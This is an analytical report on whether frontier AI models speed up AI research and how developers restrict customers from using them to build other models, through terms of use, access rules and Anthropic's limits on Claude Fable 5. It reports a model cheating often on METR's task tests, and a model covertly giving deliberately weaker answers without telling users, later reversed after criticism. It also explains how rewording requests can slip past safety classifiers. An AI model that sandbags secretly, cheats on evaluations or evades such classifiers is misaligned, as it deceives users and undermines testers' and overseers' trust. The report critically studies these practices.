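If the agent does 40% of the work 52 times faster, the whole project goes only 1.65 times faster. If f is the share of the work that the agent speeds up, the project's overall speed-up can't exceed 1 / (1 − f), however fast the agent gets. A project therefore can't double its pace until agents speed up more than half of the work.

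Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its own research, even though its models had become much better at speeding up training code. This is probably the best evidence against treating the 52-fold figure as a measure of how much models speed up research overall, since Anthropic has early access to its own models and staff who know how to use them.

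*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, summarises figures OpenAI published on how its researchers use agents. OpenAI's coding agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 29% at building environments for training and testing models. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved, so the rise may not be due only to better models.

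The report also describes a survey in which OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, this means they valued a team of six with agents about as much as a team of ten without, which would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is less than a doubling, and the figure is rough because the question was hypothetical and the respondents were enthusiastic users. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some in pretraining said they had worked ideas out with an agent.

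This much help is expensive. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used agent work that would cost a customer about $2,400 a day.

### OpenAI's self-improvement rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers AI self-improvement as well as hacking. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can do AI research and development entirely by itself, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps that up for several months.

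OpenAI says none of the GPT-5.6 models reached High. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR, an independent organisation that tests frontier models, examined GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and concluded that it did not make fully automated AI research possible. METR also tried to estimate the length of task, in human working hours, that the model could finish in half its attempts. The model cheated so often that the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither estimate reliable.

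GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public at the High level. GPT-6.2 Sol falls below it, although OpenAI rates both models Critical for hacking. A model can evidently be very good at hacking without being equally good at building other models, so a rule aimed at one ability will miss some models that have the other.

The rating is OpenAI's own judgement, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on the tests behind it. For GPT-5.2, in December 2025, OpenAI used four tests in this category. One checked whether the model could reproduce code changes that OpenAI's staff had made, and another used problems that had delayed OpenAI's own projects. The other two were MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning contests, and PaperBench, in which the model must reproduce the results of research papers. Tests like these can show that a model does an engineer's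 tasks, but they are less good at showing that it makes a whole research group faster, which is what the definition of High concerns.

A High rating does not by itself stop customers from using GPT-6.2 Astra to build models. The 2025 framework's safeguard for this level was tighter security to keep the model from being stolen. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI responded to the new rating by monitoring the model more closely and checking whether it behaves as intended, and doubts that this would be enough if it mattered most. These measures address theft and a model acting against its developer's wishes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the rating but mentions no limit on customers' model-building work, which leaves open whether OpenAI has one.

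### The case for restricting engineering help

A company might have a decent pretrained model and plenty of chips, but few people who can run reinforcement learning well. It might also plan to publish its next model after very little safety testing. If a frontier model did most of the engineering, the company might take one year instead of two to build a model that hacks well, and defenders would have a year less to prepare.

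*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development (2025)* makes a broader form of this argument. If AI systems automate AI development, dangerous abilities may improve so fast that governments don't notice new threats, including cyberattacks, in time to respond. Automation also makes such abilities more likely to spread, for instance through stolen models.

The company's model would learn to hack from the company's own data and practice tasks, so this argument, unlike the one about transferring hacking skill, doesn't require the new model to be trained on the frontier model's outputs. Hiding reasoning traces would achieve little, because the company only needs working code. Cyber safeguards wouldn't help much either, since a request to fix a slow training script has nothing to do with hacking. A developer that takes this argument seriously has to limit help with model-building itself,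 as Anthropic has done, and such a limit also affects careful companies and university researchers.

The argument also mixes two motives. Preventing cyber misuse is mostly a matter of stopping careless or hostile developers, but anyone who wants to slow AI-driven AI development should worry at least as much about the frontier companies, which have the best models and the most chips. A company that refuses to help customers build models while its own researchers use agents heavily slows down its competitors but not itself. The refusal may still reduce the risk from careless developers, but it also gives the company a commercial advantage.

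The effect of a restriction depends on what the company would use instead. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so no American developer can withdraw it. In *TrainExplorer*'s results for Qwen3-4B, switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to Kimi K3 lowers the score from 36.5 to 30.3. The company would keep about 26 of the 32 points that Sol had gained over the untrained model, so most of the help on this task is available from an open-weight model. This result covers one small model on one chip, and GPT-6.2 Astra may have a much bigger lead over the open-weight alternatives, especially on long and difficult projects.

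Anthropic's failure to find a doubling is weaker evidence about other developers. Anthropic already employs some of the best engineers in the field, so an AI agent adds relatively little there, but a company short of engineers could gain far more. An agent can't supply chips, though. Rank and colleagues note that official post-training takes thousands of GPU hours, and pretraining takes far more, so a small group with a very good agent would still be limited by its computing power.

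None of the seven tests in PostTrainBench involves hacking, and nobody appears to have measured how well an agent can train another model to hack. There is some reason to expect success, because agents do best when the goal is narrow and the score is clear, as in capture-the-flag challenges. CTF-Dojo's student model also improved at these challenges after only a few hundred examples. Breaking into a defended company network, however, gives much less frequent feedback, and building realistic practice networks is closer to the environment-building work that OpenAI's agents still usually fail at.

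## Terms of use and access rules

The oldest restriction on using a closed model to help train other models is the contract that customers accept before they can use the closed model. The table compares the business terms of four American developers: OpenAI's *Business terms*, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026). SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, makes the Grok models. The last row covers the licence for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, which Henderson and Lemley (2024) describe in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*.

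| Developer | What customers may not do | What they may do | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use outputs to develop AI models "that compete with our products and services"; attempt "model extraction" | Train classifiers that they don't distribute; fine-tune OpenAI's own models | None in the clause |
| Anthropic | Use the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" | Train models that don't compete, such as classifiers and summarisers | Safety and competition, on a help page |
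| Google | Use the service "to develop models that compete"; "extract or replicate any component" of it | Train models that don't compete | None in the clause |
| SpaceXSI | Use outputs to train language models "or other artificial intelligence systems" | Whatever training their order form expressly permits | None in the clause |
| Meta (Llama 3.1) | – | Train other models on outputs, if the new model's name begins with "Llama" | – |

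SpaceXSI's rule is the strictest, since it covers every AI system, however small. The other three closed-model developers' rules depend largely on the meaning of "compete". If the insurer trains a model to file letters under water damage, storm damage or theft, that model is a classifier, so Anthropic allows it, and so does OpenAI if the insurer keeps it in-house. A model that drafts replies is harder to place. The insurer isn't selling a chatbot, but Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* lists models for "open-ended text generation" among the prohibited uses. The page also allows summarisation tools but forbids customers to use outputs "as training targets", which is how most engineers would train a summariser. A cautious insurer would ask for written permission.

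Anthropic and Google restrict the use of both their services and the outputs. A company that asks Claude to repair the training script for a rival chatbot therefore breaks Anthropic's terms even if none of Claude's text enters the training data. OpenAI's clause mentions only outputs, but a repaired script is also an output, and the company would be using it to develop a competing model. As written, all three developers' terms cover engineering help as well as distillation. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* repeats Anthropic's restriction, so buying Claude through AWS does not avoid it.

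The bans on extraction are broad enough to cover attempts to obtain hidden reasoning. OpenAI also forbids consumers from bypassing its "protective measures". According to Henderson and Lemley, it began threatening in September 2024 to ban users who tried to trick a model into revealing its hidden reasoning.

Anthropic's help page gives the familiar safety reason, that a student model operates outAnthropic's safeguards and monitoring, and a commercial one, that customers shouldn't use its infrastructure and investment to build direct competitors. The clause's wording fits the commercial reason much better, because it prohibits a well-supervised chatbot that competes with Claude but might allow a dangerous model built for a purpose Anthropic doesn't serve. Separate rules against malicious use would apply to the dangerous model. SpaceXSI's ban covers both models, but a customer can negotiate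 an exception in its order form, which makes the ban look more like a term of sale than a safety limit.

### Open-weight licences

Meta's July 2023 licence for Llama 2 barred people from using the model or its outputs "to improve any other large language model", apart from Llama 2 and its derivatives. A university group could fine-tune Llama 2, but it could not use Llama 2's answers to train another company's model, such as Alibaba's Qwen. A year later, with Llama 3.1, Meta dropped this restriction and instead required the resulting model's name to begin with "Llama".

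The old rule would have been very hard to enforce, because people run Llama on their own machines. Meta had already tried to control the first Llama model by sending takedown notices to websites that hosted unofficial copies, but it gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the notices.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 under the MIT licence, a very permissive standard software licence, and explicitly allowed people to distil it into other models. Google took a middle course with its open-weight Gemma models. The *Gemma Terms of Use* count a model distilled from Gemma's outputs as a "Model Derivative", so Google's conditions on derivatives also apply to the distilled model.

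Under the Frontier Model Forum's definition, distilling DeepSeek-R1 is authorised and distilling Claude for a rival product is adversarial. This distinction is a weak guide to danger, because the student model can lack safeguards in either case. Claude may well be the more capable teacher, but its capability doesn't depend on its licence.

### Who may buy access

Developers also restrict who can become a customer. Google serves developers only in the regions it lists. Anthropic has long refused to sell in China, but a Chinese group could once buy access to Claude through a subsidiary registered elsewhere. Anthropic ended this in September 2025 by refusing any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from unsupported regions.

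Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force Chinese-owned companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these companies might use Claude for military purposes. It said they could also use distillation to advance their own models and then compete with American and allied companies. The rule is therefore openly meant to protect the national lead in AI, as well as security, and it less directly serves a commercial motive. It applies whatever a customer plans to do, so a Chinese-owned insurer that wants to sort claim letters also loses access.

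Ownership rules are hard to enforce if the developer doesn't know who its customers are. Since April 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document before they can use some of its most advanced models, saying that a small minority of developers deliberately broke its usage policies. The check makes it harder to open hundreds of accounts under invented names, but it can't show who is paying the verified person or where the outputs go.

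The most prominent refusal so far concerns an American customer, the maker of Cursor, a popular coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several developers. SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February 2026, agreed in June to buy the company for $60 billion. The purchase closed on 14 August, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would wind down Cursor's contract, and proposed to end access on 12 November.

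OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, given its "experience with Elon Musk's companies violating contracts". Shah and Kalia (2026) report that OpenAI gave the example of the social network X, which it said had breached its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it. They also report that the Cursor agreement gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, which helps explain why OpenAI decided so quickly.

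This reason is about trust and doesn't mention hacking. OpenAI would have had grounds for concern even if Musk's companies had a clean record. Fortune (2026) quotes SpaceX as saying it had spent months training a model jointly with Cursor, and reports that the purchase was meant to give SpaceX a coding agent to rival OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A tool like Cursor handles large numbers of coding requests and answers, the material a developer of coding agents would most like to train on.

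A commercial motive for the withdrawal is just as easy to support. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), a market analyst's assessment, says model access has become "a competitive instrument" and predicts that Codex will benefit. It also notes that programmers can still use OpenAI's models in Cursor by entering their own API keys, the codes that identify a paying account. Some of OpenAI's outputs will therefore still appear in SpaceX's product, which is a sizeable gap if OpenAI mainly wanted to keep them out of a rival's training data.

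### What a court might enforce

Suppose a start-up with an ordinary paid account collects 50,000 answers from Claude, trains a rival chatbot on them and starts selling it. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think Anthropic would have a hard time suing under American law.

A copyright claim over model outputs would probably fail at once because American copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office applied that rule to AI-generated material in 2023, and a federal appeals court upheld it in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which concerned an image whose owner had named a machine as its only author. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI also assign whatever rights they might have in the outputs to the customer. Anthropic makes this conditional on the customer following its terms, but if the outputs had no copyright, Anthropic gets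 nothing back when the customer breaks those terms.

The remaining claim is breach of contract. The start-up accepted Anthropic's terms when it opened its account, and most American courts would treat that as a valid agreement. Preemption is the harder problem, because contract claims arise under state law, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. If Congress has left a text free for anyone to copy, a company arguably shouldn't be able to take that freedom away through its standard terms.

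Courts disagree about when copyright law blocks a contract claim. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, so it isn't equivalent to copyright, which binds everybody. Under that approach, Anthropic's claim would probably survive. The federal appeals court in New York took a different view in 2022, when it ruled against Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius had accused Google of copying its transcriptions and displaying them in search results. It didn't own the lyrics, so it sued over its terms of service, and the court rejected the claim as an attempt to control copying. Henderson and Lemley consider distillation almost exactly the same situation.

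They also rely on a 2024 decision by William Alsup, a federal trial judge in California. X had sued Bright Data, a company that collected and sold public posts from X. Alsup ruled that X was trying to set up a "private copyright system" over posts that belonged to its users. He found that enforcing X's terms would have removed the public's right to fair use, which allows some copying without permission, and restricted material that Congress had left free, such as user names.

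The comparison with a frontier model is imperfect, though, because Genius and X wanted to control text that other people had written and anyone could read online. Claude's answers exist only because a customer with an account asked and paid for them. A judge might reasonably see the start-up as having broken a service agreement rather than copied public text. Alsup also said that he was not concerned with contracts negotiated between two sophisticated companies, so a custom agreement with a large customer should be easier to enforce than terms that millions of people click through. Henderson and Lemley accept that some terms may be enforceable where the user actually agreed to them, especially in courts that follow the Chicago decision.

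Anthropic might gain little even from a successful claim. It would have to show how much the breach had cost it, which is difficult for a company that says it doesn't own the answers. The contract also binds only the start-up, so it wouldn't stop a second company from training on the 50,000 answers if the start-up posted them online. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, records that Anthropic also forbids customers to support a third party's attempt to build a competing product. That rule could help against a start-up that knowingly collects data for someone else, but it doesn't bind the second company.

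SpaceXSI requires business customers to hold their own users to terms at least as protective as its own. But those terms don't bind other people who find an answer that one of those users has posted publicly. Henderson and Lemley point out that people constantly add model outputs to public datasets, sometimes without disclosing it, so a developer can unknowingly train on ChatGPT's text.

Other laws offer little more. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, once let website owners sue people for breaking their terms. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that someone with lawful access doesn't violate the Act by using that access for a forbidden purpose. A company that Anthropic has refused to serve and that gets in with false identities is in a different position because it never had permission. Rules about who may buy access could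 therefore be easier to enforce than rules about training, although the courts would have to settle how far using a false name counts as unauthorized access. Trade secret law is a poor fit because it expressly allows people to study a product to work out how it functions.

As of the end of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for money or an injunction to enforce such terms. They suspect that developers are wary of winning as well as losing, because a ruling that standard terms can forbid training would help websites sue the developers. These companies trained their own models on text from billions of web pages, sometimes against the websites' terms.

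In practice, the main penalty is loss of access. A developer can close an account without going to court, and developers do ban accounts they catch collecting training data. SpaceXSI reserves the right to monitor use and to block individual requests or answers without notice. It normally gives customers at least two business days to fix a violation before suspending them, except in a security emergency.

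This is a serious limitation for the cyber-risk argument. The threat of a lawsuit works best on companies with assets in the United States, a reputation to protect and a legal department, which are also the least likely to build a hacking model without safeguards. A criminal group, or a company that an American court can't easily reach, loses only its account and can try to open another.

### The competition objection

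Henderson and Lemley also think that bans on competing models *should* be unenforceable. Competition law generally lets a company choose its customers. LinkedIn, for example, defeated claims that it had broken antitrust law by refusing to let the analytics company hiQ collect its public profiles. But courts are more suspicious when a company offers access on condition that the buyer won't compete. In 2024 a California court let a case against LinkedIn proceed over claims that it gave companies better access to its data if they signed non-competition agreements. Agreements between direct rivals not to compete are commonly illegal.

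Henderson and Lemley also accuse AI companies of hypocrisy for defending training on other people's work as fair use while forbidding others to train on theirs. If the courts accept both positions, a few companies that trained on the open web early will have an advantage that later companies can't get in the same way. Henderson and Lemley think this concentration of power may itself be dangerous.

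Anthropic's help page gives the developers' basic reply, which is that customers can build almost anything with Claude's outputs except a substitute for Claude, and that it is normal for a company to stop customers from using its service to undermine it. This argument has some merit, since developers would have less reason to pay for the next frontier model if rivals could copy its best skills cheaply. But writers and publishers can make the same argument about their own work, and the developers have mostly rejected it when they have.

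How much the clauses harm competition depends on what other models are available. A new company that can't use Claude as a teacher model can use DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi, so no single developer's terms shut it out of the market. The availability of these models also weakens the safety case for the clauses. If the closed models pulled far ahead, the terms would matter more for security, but they would also do more to protect their developers from competition.

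A narrower clause would avoid much of this conflict. Henderson and Lemley expect terms against specific harmful uses to fare better in court than bans on competition, because such terms protect the public and don't simply recreate copyright. A developer worried about hacking could forbid customers from training any model for attacks, or from releasing a model trained on its outputs that has strong cyber capabilities and no safeguards, without restricting harmless competitors. The clause would still bind only people who had agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to prohibit the harmful uses directly, and they advise developers to put more effort into technical measures than into contracts.

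## Anthropic's limits on requests about frontier model development

In June 2026, Anthropic tried to enforce part of its ban on competing models through the product itself instead of relying on the contract. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had offered to the public. One paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, which describes its abilities and safety tests, disclosed that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help with building frontier models and that users would not be able to see when this happened. By 11 June Anthropic had apologised and switched to a visible limit, which it later extended to other models.

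### What Anthropic restricted

Anthropic calls the restricted work frontier LLM (large language model) development. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, reproduced the original paragraph, which Anthropic later rewrote. The original gave three examples: building pretraining pipelines, which gather and clean enormous amounts of text and feed it to a model; distributed training infrastructure, which splits a training run across many chips and keeps it going when some fail; and designing ML accelerators, the chips themselves. The insurer that fine-tunes an open-weight model on claim letters does none of this work.

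Anthropic's stated reason was that recent models could speed up their own development. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, quotes Anthropic at greater length. In that extract, Anthropic worried about raising the overall pace of AI development, and especially about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It said it was uncertain how severe these risks were.

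Anthropic's reason for limiting model building was separate from the cyber-risk argument. Fable 5 had other classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. Anthropic made those visible from the start and hid only the limit on model building. When one of the visible classifiers flagged a request, the request went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and the user saw a notice. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

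Anthropic expected the hidden limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The limit could still affect a large share of those organisations' requests. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and each sent an average number of requests, the limit would affect 30% of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, it would affect 3%.

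Other parts of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the same model with fewer restrictions, for vetted partners) make the safety reason for the limits harder to assess. Anthropic concluded that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers and had not crossed the company's danger threshold for automated research. The limits were therefore a precaution, although a developer with fewer good engineers may gain more from the model than Anthropic does.

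### From request to intervention

A classifier scores how likely a request is to belong to a restricted category, and the developer's system intervenes if the score is high enough. Anthropic's classifiers check all of the model's input, including files, search results and stored memories, so an attached document can trigger one.

In an invented example with scores from 0 to 1, the insurer's request to repair a fine-tuning script scores 0.1. A lecturer's question about how companies split a model across chips scores 0.55, and a request to debug a pretraining run on 10,000 chips scores 0.9. A threshold of 0.7 would flag only the last one.

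The developer with the 10,000 chips might, however, reword its request until it scores 0.6. To catch the disguised version, Anthropic could lower the threshold to 0.5. The difference of 0.2 is a safety margin. With s(x) for the score of everything the model reads, τ for the threshold that best separates undisguised requests, and m for the margin, the rule is:

flag the request if s(x) ≥ τ − m

A wider margin catches more disguised requests, but it also blocks harmless ones, such as a lecturer's. Anthropic used the term margin for its cyber classifiers in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. It chose a wider margin for that model because the model had become better at hacking, and accepted that the classifiers would continue to block some harmless work. Anthropic made a similar choice for Fable 5 as a whole, prioritizing broad coverage so that it could launch sooner and promising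 to make the classifiers more precise afterwards.

A developer can refuse a flagged request or use fallback, which hands the request to a less capable model. Anthropic originally planned for Fable 5 to answer such requests itself, but less well. The card listed three ways to do this without explaining them.

The simplest method is to change the prompt before Fable 5 reads it. The system could rewrite the request or add an instruction the user doesn't see, such as one to keep the answer general and leave out working code.

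A steering vector acts on the model's internal activity instead. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h, for every token. Researchers can run the model on two sets of texts, say detailed engineering advice and vague advice, and subtract the average list for one from the average for the other. The result, v, is a direction that roughly stands for the difference between the two. Adding some of it while the model works pushes the answer that way:

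h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Steering doesn't change the model's parameters, so the system can apply it to some requests and not others.

The last method, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters untouched. In the best-known version, a table of parameters W gets a correction made from two much thinner tables, B and A:

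W' = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A developer could train such an add-on to produce weaker answers about model building and load it only for flagged requests. Anthropic did not say which of the three methods it would use for which requests, or how much worse the answers would be.

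The difference between hidden weakening and refusal or fallback matters most to someone who acts on the answer. An engineer might ask why a training job keeps stalling. If the model refuses, she knows she has to look elsewhere. If the request falls back to Opus 4.8, she gets an answer labelled as coming from that model and can treat it with a little more caution. If the answer is secretly weakened, she might spend two days on a plausible suggestion that doesn't work, unable to tell whether the cause was the limit, an ordinary model mistake or something she did herself.

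### Trust, measurement and power

Critics responded within hours, including people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected several of their reactions. Lambert, who had most recently led work on open models at the research institute AI2, called it appalling to lose access for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser now at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the policy "secret sabotage". He thought it greatly strengthened the claim that AI safety is hype used to justify monopolistic behaviour.

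Lambert's essay is more careful than his first reaction. He found the visible cyber and biology filters irritating but consistent, and well within Anthropic's rights. He objected to a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user, which he considered misaligned by definition. He also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, as it did in the other areas. Anthropic adopted almost exactly this approach two days later.

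Anthropic's Fable 5 card lists undermining research at other large AI developers as one way a misaligned model could cause harm. Someone at such a developer who received subtly poor advice from Fable 5 could not have told whether the model was sabotaging them or a safeguard was working as planned. Customers who can't rule out that an answer was deliberately weakened also have less reason to report a bad one as a fault, so real faults might go unnoticed for longer.

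Hidden weakening would also have made outside tests unreliable. A group measuring how well Fable 5 builds other models might have unknowingly tested the weakened version and concluded that the model was less capable than it is. That error would have been worst in the area Anthropic was worried about. Experiments that used the model as a tool would have suffered too. If a researcher had asked Fable 5 to write the code for two training methods and the classifier had flagged only one, the comparison would have been invalid. Lambert noted that published scores need a caveat even when the fallback is visible, because the public gets Opus 4.8's answers to some prompts. But testers can then count the affected cases and remove them.

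Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, attacked Anthropic's reasoning. He argued that if the goal is to slow AI that improves itself, the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research but let everyone else do so. By definition, the frontier would then not advance. He said Anthropic had done the reverse by denying others this use while keeping it for itself, so the frontier would advance and Anthropic's lead would grow. Howard doesn't want to slow such research himself, but he argued that anyone who does should start with their own company.

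His proposal works only while the leader stays ahead. Once a competitor uses the leader's model to build a better one, the ban shifts to that competitor, which may never have agreed to it. The proposal would also speed up the developers Anthropic was worried about, those with weaker safeguards. But his criticism of Anthropic still holds, because a limit on customers does not restrict the company's own use.

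Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried that the limits would hurt research outside AI. He joked bitterly that Fable 5 would help with Alzheimer's disease but become "a bit dumb" about the AI part. The three published examples don't cover ordinary machine learning in medicine, and Fable 5's biology classifier was probably a bigger obstacle to that work. But a group training a large biological model across many chips could still have come close to the limit. While the limit was hidden, nobody outside Anthropic could check where it began.

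### The reversal and the case for hiding

On 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the limit visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduced the company's apology, in which it admitted having "made the wrong tradeoff". Requests flagged for frontier development would fall back to Opus 4.8, as cyber and biology requests already did. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June and recorded the change in a list of corrections at the front. The revised paragraph omits the 0.03% estimate and the remark that recent models can speed up their own development, but keeps the concern about developers with weaker safeguards.

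Anthropic apologized only for hiding the restriction. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would keep downgrading some requests, partly because its terms forbid customers to build competing models with Claude. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the category altogether. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the original version a serious mistake that Anthropic had fixed within 48 hours. Lambert accepted that the new version addressed a key concern but did not accept that it restored trust.

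Anthropic first chose a hidden safeguard for a technical reason. People can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time. A hidden one can be targeted more narrowly, which would have let the company launch quickly while flagging very few harmless requests.

The reasoning is sound as far as evasion goes. If the limit is visible, a developer trying to get around it can keep rewording a request until the notice stops appearing. To defend against this, Anthropic has to limit a wider range of requests, which affects more lecturers. If the limit is hidden, the developer has to judge from the quality of the answers whether it has been caught.

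That takes many more attempts. Suppose Fable 5's full answers to some kind of engineering request work with probability p_1, and its weakened answers with probability p_2. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the developer needs roughly this many answers of each kind:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2)] / (p_1 − p_2)²

If full answers work 70% of the time and weakened ones 50%, n is about 90. A visible block reveals itself in one attempt.

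By the same formula, if weakened answers worked only 10% of the time, about seven of each kind would be enough to notice the difference. A limit therefore has to be mild to stay hidden, and a mild limit doesn't slow a frontier developer much. Such a developer also routinely runs and tests its code, so it would discard many of the bad answers. The people most likely to be fooled ask only a few questions and can't check the answers, and they rarely build frontier models.

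An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives (harmless requests that the classifier flags) while the company refined the visible version. The 0.03% estimate was for the hidden design, so it can't be used to predict how often the visible one triggers. The visible version still seems better on balance, even though the hidden one would have wronged fewer people, because researchers who are wrongly flagged now know about it and can use another model.

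Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June to comply with US export controls and restored access on 1 July, so few people had time to try either version that month.

### What happens to a flagged request now

In Claude's apps, a flagged request automatically goes to an Opus model, and a notice explains the switch. The conversation stays with that model until the user switches back, but the original request may then trigger the classifier again if it's still in the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

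Companies that build on Claude through its software interface (API) get a refusal by default. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for these customers, explains that the response labels the refusal by category, here "frontier_llm", so that their software can react. A company can choose up to three fallback models to answer instead or leave the choice to Anthropic. For about an hour after a fallback, the system sends later requests in that conversation straight to the model that took over. This avoids repeating the whole check on a conversation that would probably fail it.

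According to the same guide, Anthropic also counters probing by billing for blocked requests about frontier development, which is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. It doesn't bill for cyber requests that it blocks before the model has written anything. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 1,000 tokens costs one cent, and 10,000 of them cost $100. That is negligible for a company that trains frontier models, so the risk of losing its account is probably a much stronger deterrent. Anthropic justifies the charge by citing a low volume of false positives in this category as of September 2026, but it gives no figure. It also warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the classifier, and those customers are billed too.

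### Later models

| Model (2026) | Limit on frontier LLM development | Examples given |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 9 June | Hidden weakening | Pretraining pipelines, distributed training, accelerator design |
| Fable 5, from 11 June | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 | The same |
| Opus 5, July | None | – |
| Fable 5.1, September | Visible fallback to an Opus model | Distributed training, accelerator design, kernels for certain non-standard chips |
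| Opus 5.5, September | Visible fallback to Opus 5 | Kernels for certain accelerators |

The later examples come from two Anthropic help pages, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The first covers both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so the newer wording now applies to the older model too. A kernel is a small program that does one kind of calculation on a chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. Engineers must write kernels for each type of chip, and a good one can make training much faster.

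Anthropic doesn't specify which chips count as non-standard. Nvidia's chips already have many well-tuned kernels, so help with writing new ones is most useful to developers that use other chips. Such a developer could be a Chinese company cut off from Nvidia's best products or an American company designing its own chips. Restricting help to the Chinese company would fit the national-lead motive, and restricting help to the American one would fit the business motive, but Anthropic doesn't give either as the reason for this wording.

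The examples no longer include pretraining pipelines. The omission may not be significant, because both pages introduce their examples with "such as" and neither fully defines the category. A cautious reader would assume that pretraining work can still trigger the classifier.

Opus 5 has no classifier to flag requests about frontier model development. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic judged the model's AI research and development abilities comparable to those of Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5. So from late July, a developer whose request Fable 5 had flagged could put it to Opus 5 instead and expect help of about the same quality. Fable 5 may still be better at a particular restricted task, since the comparison is of overall ability, but it's hard to see how the limit on Fable 5 slowed anyone much after that.

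Opus 5.5 closed the gap for the newest models only. Its flagged requests go to Opus 5, so a developer whose request is flagged in September gets a model roughly as good at this work as the one Anthropic thought too helpful in June. Anthropic may be trying to keep other developers slightly behind its best models rather than to keep any fixed level of ability from them. Such a policy would both slow other developers slightly and protect Anthropic's lead, so the policy doesn't show which of the two the company cares about more.

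Other details point towards a business motive. The API guide describes the category as help with developing competing models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict, and mentions no safety risk. A heading in the Fable 5 card refers to "competitive use safeguards". Anthropic also runs verification programmes through which security firms and biology laboratories can apply for fewer restrictions, but its help pages offer no such route for model building. If Anthropic were worried only about developers with poor safeguards, one would expect it to give careful developers a way to show that theirs are good. Checking a competitor's safeguards would be difficult, though, and Anthropic might not want to do it.

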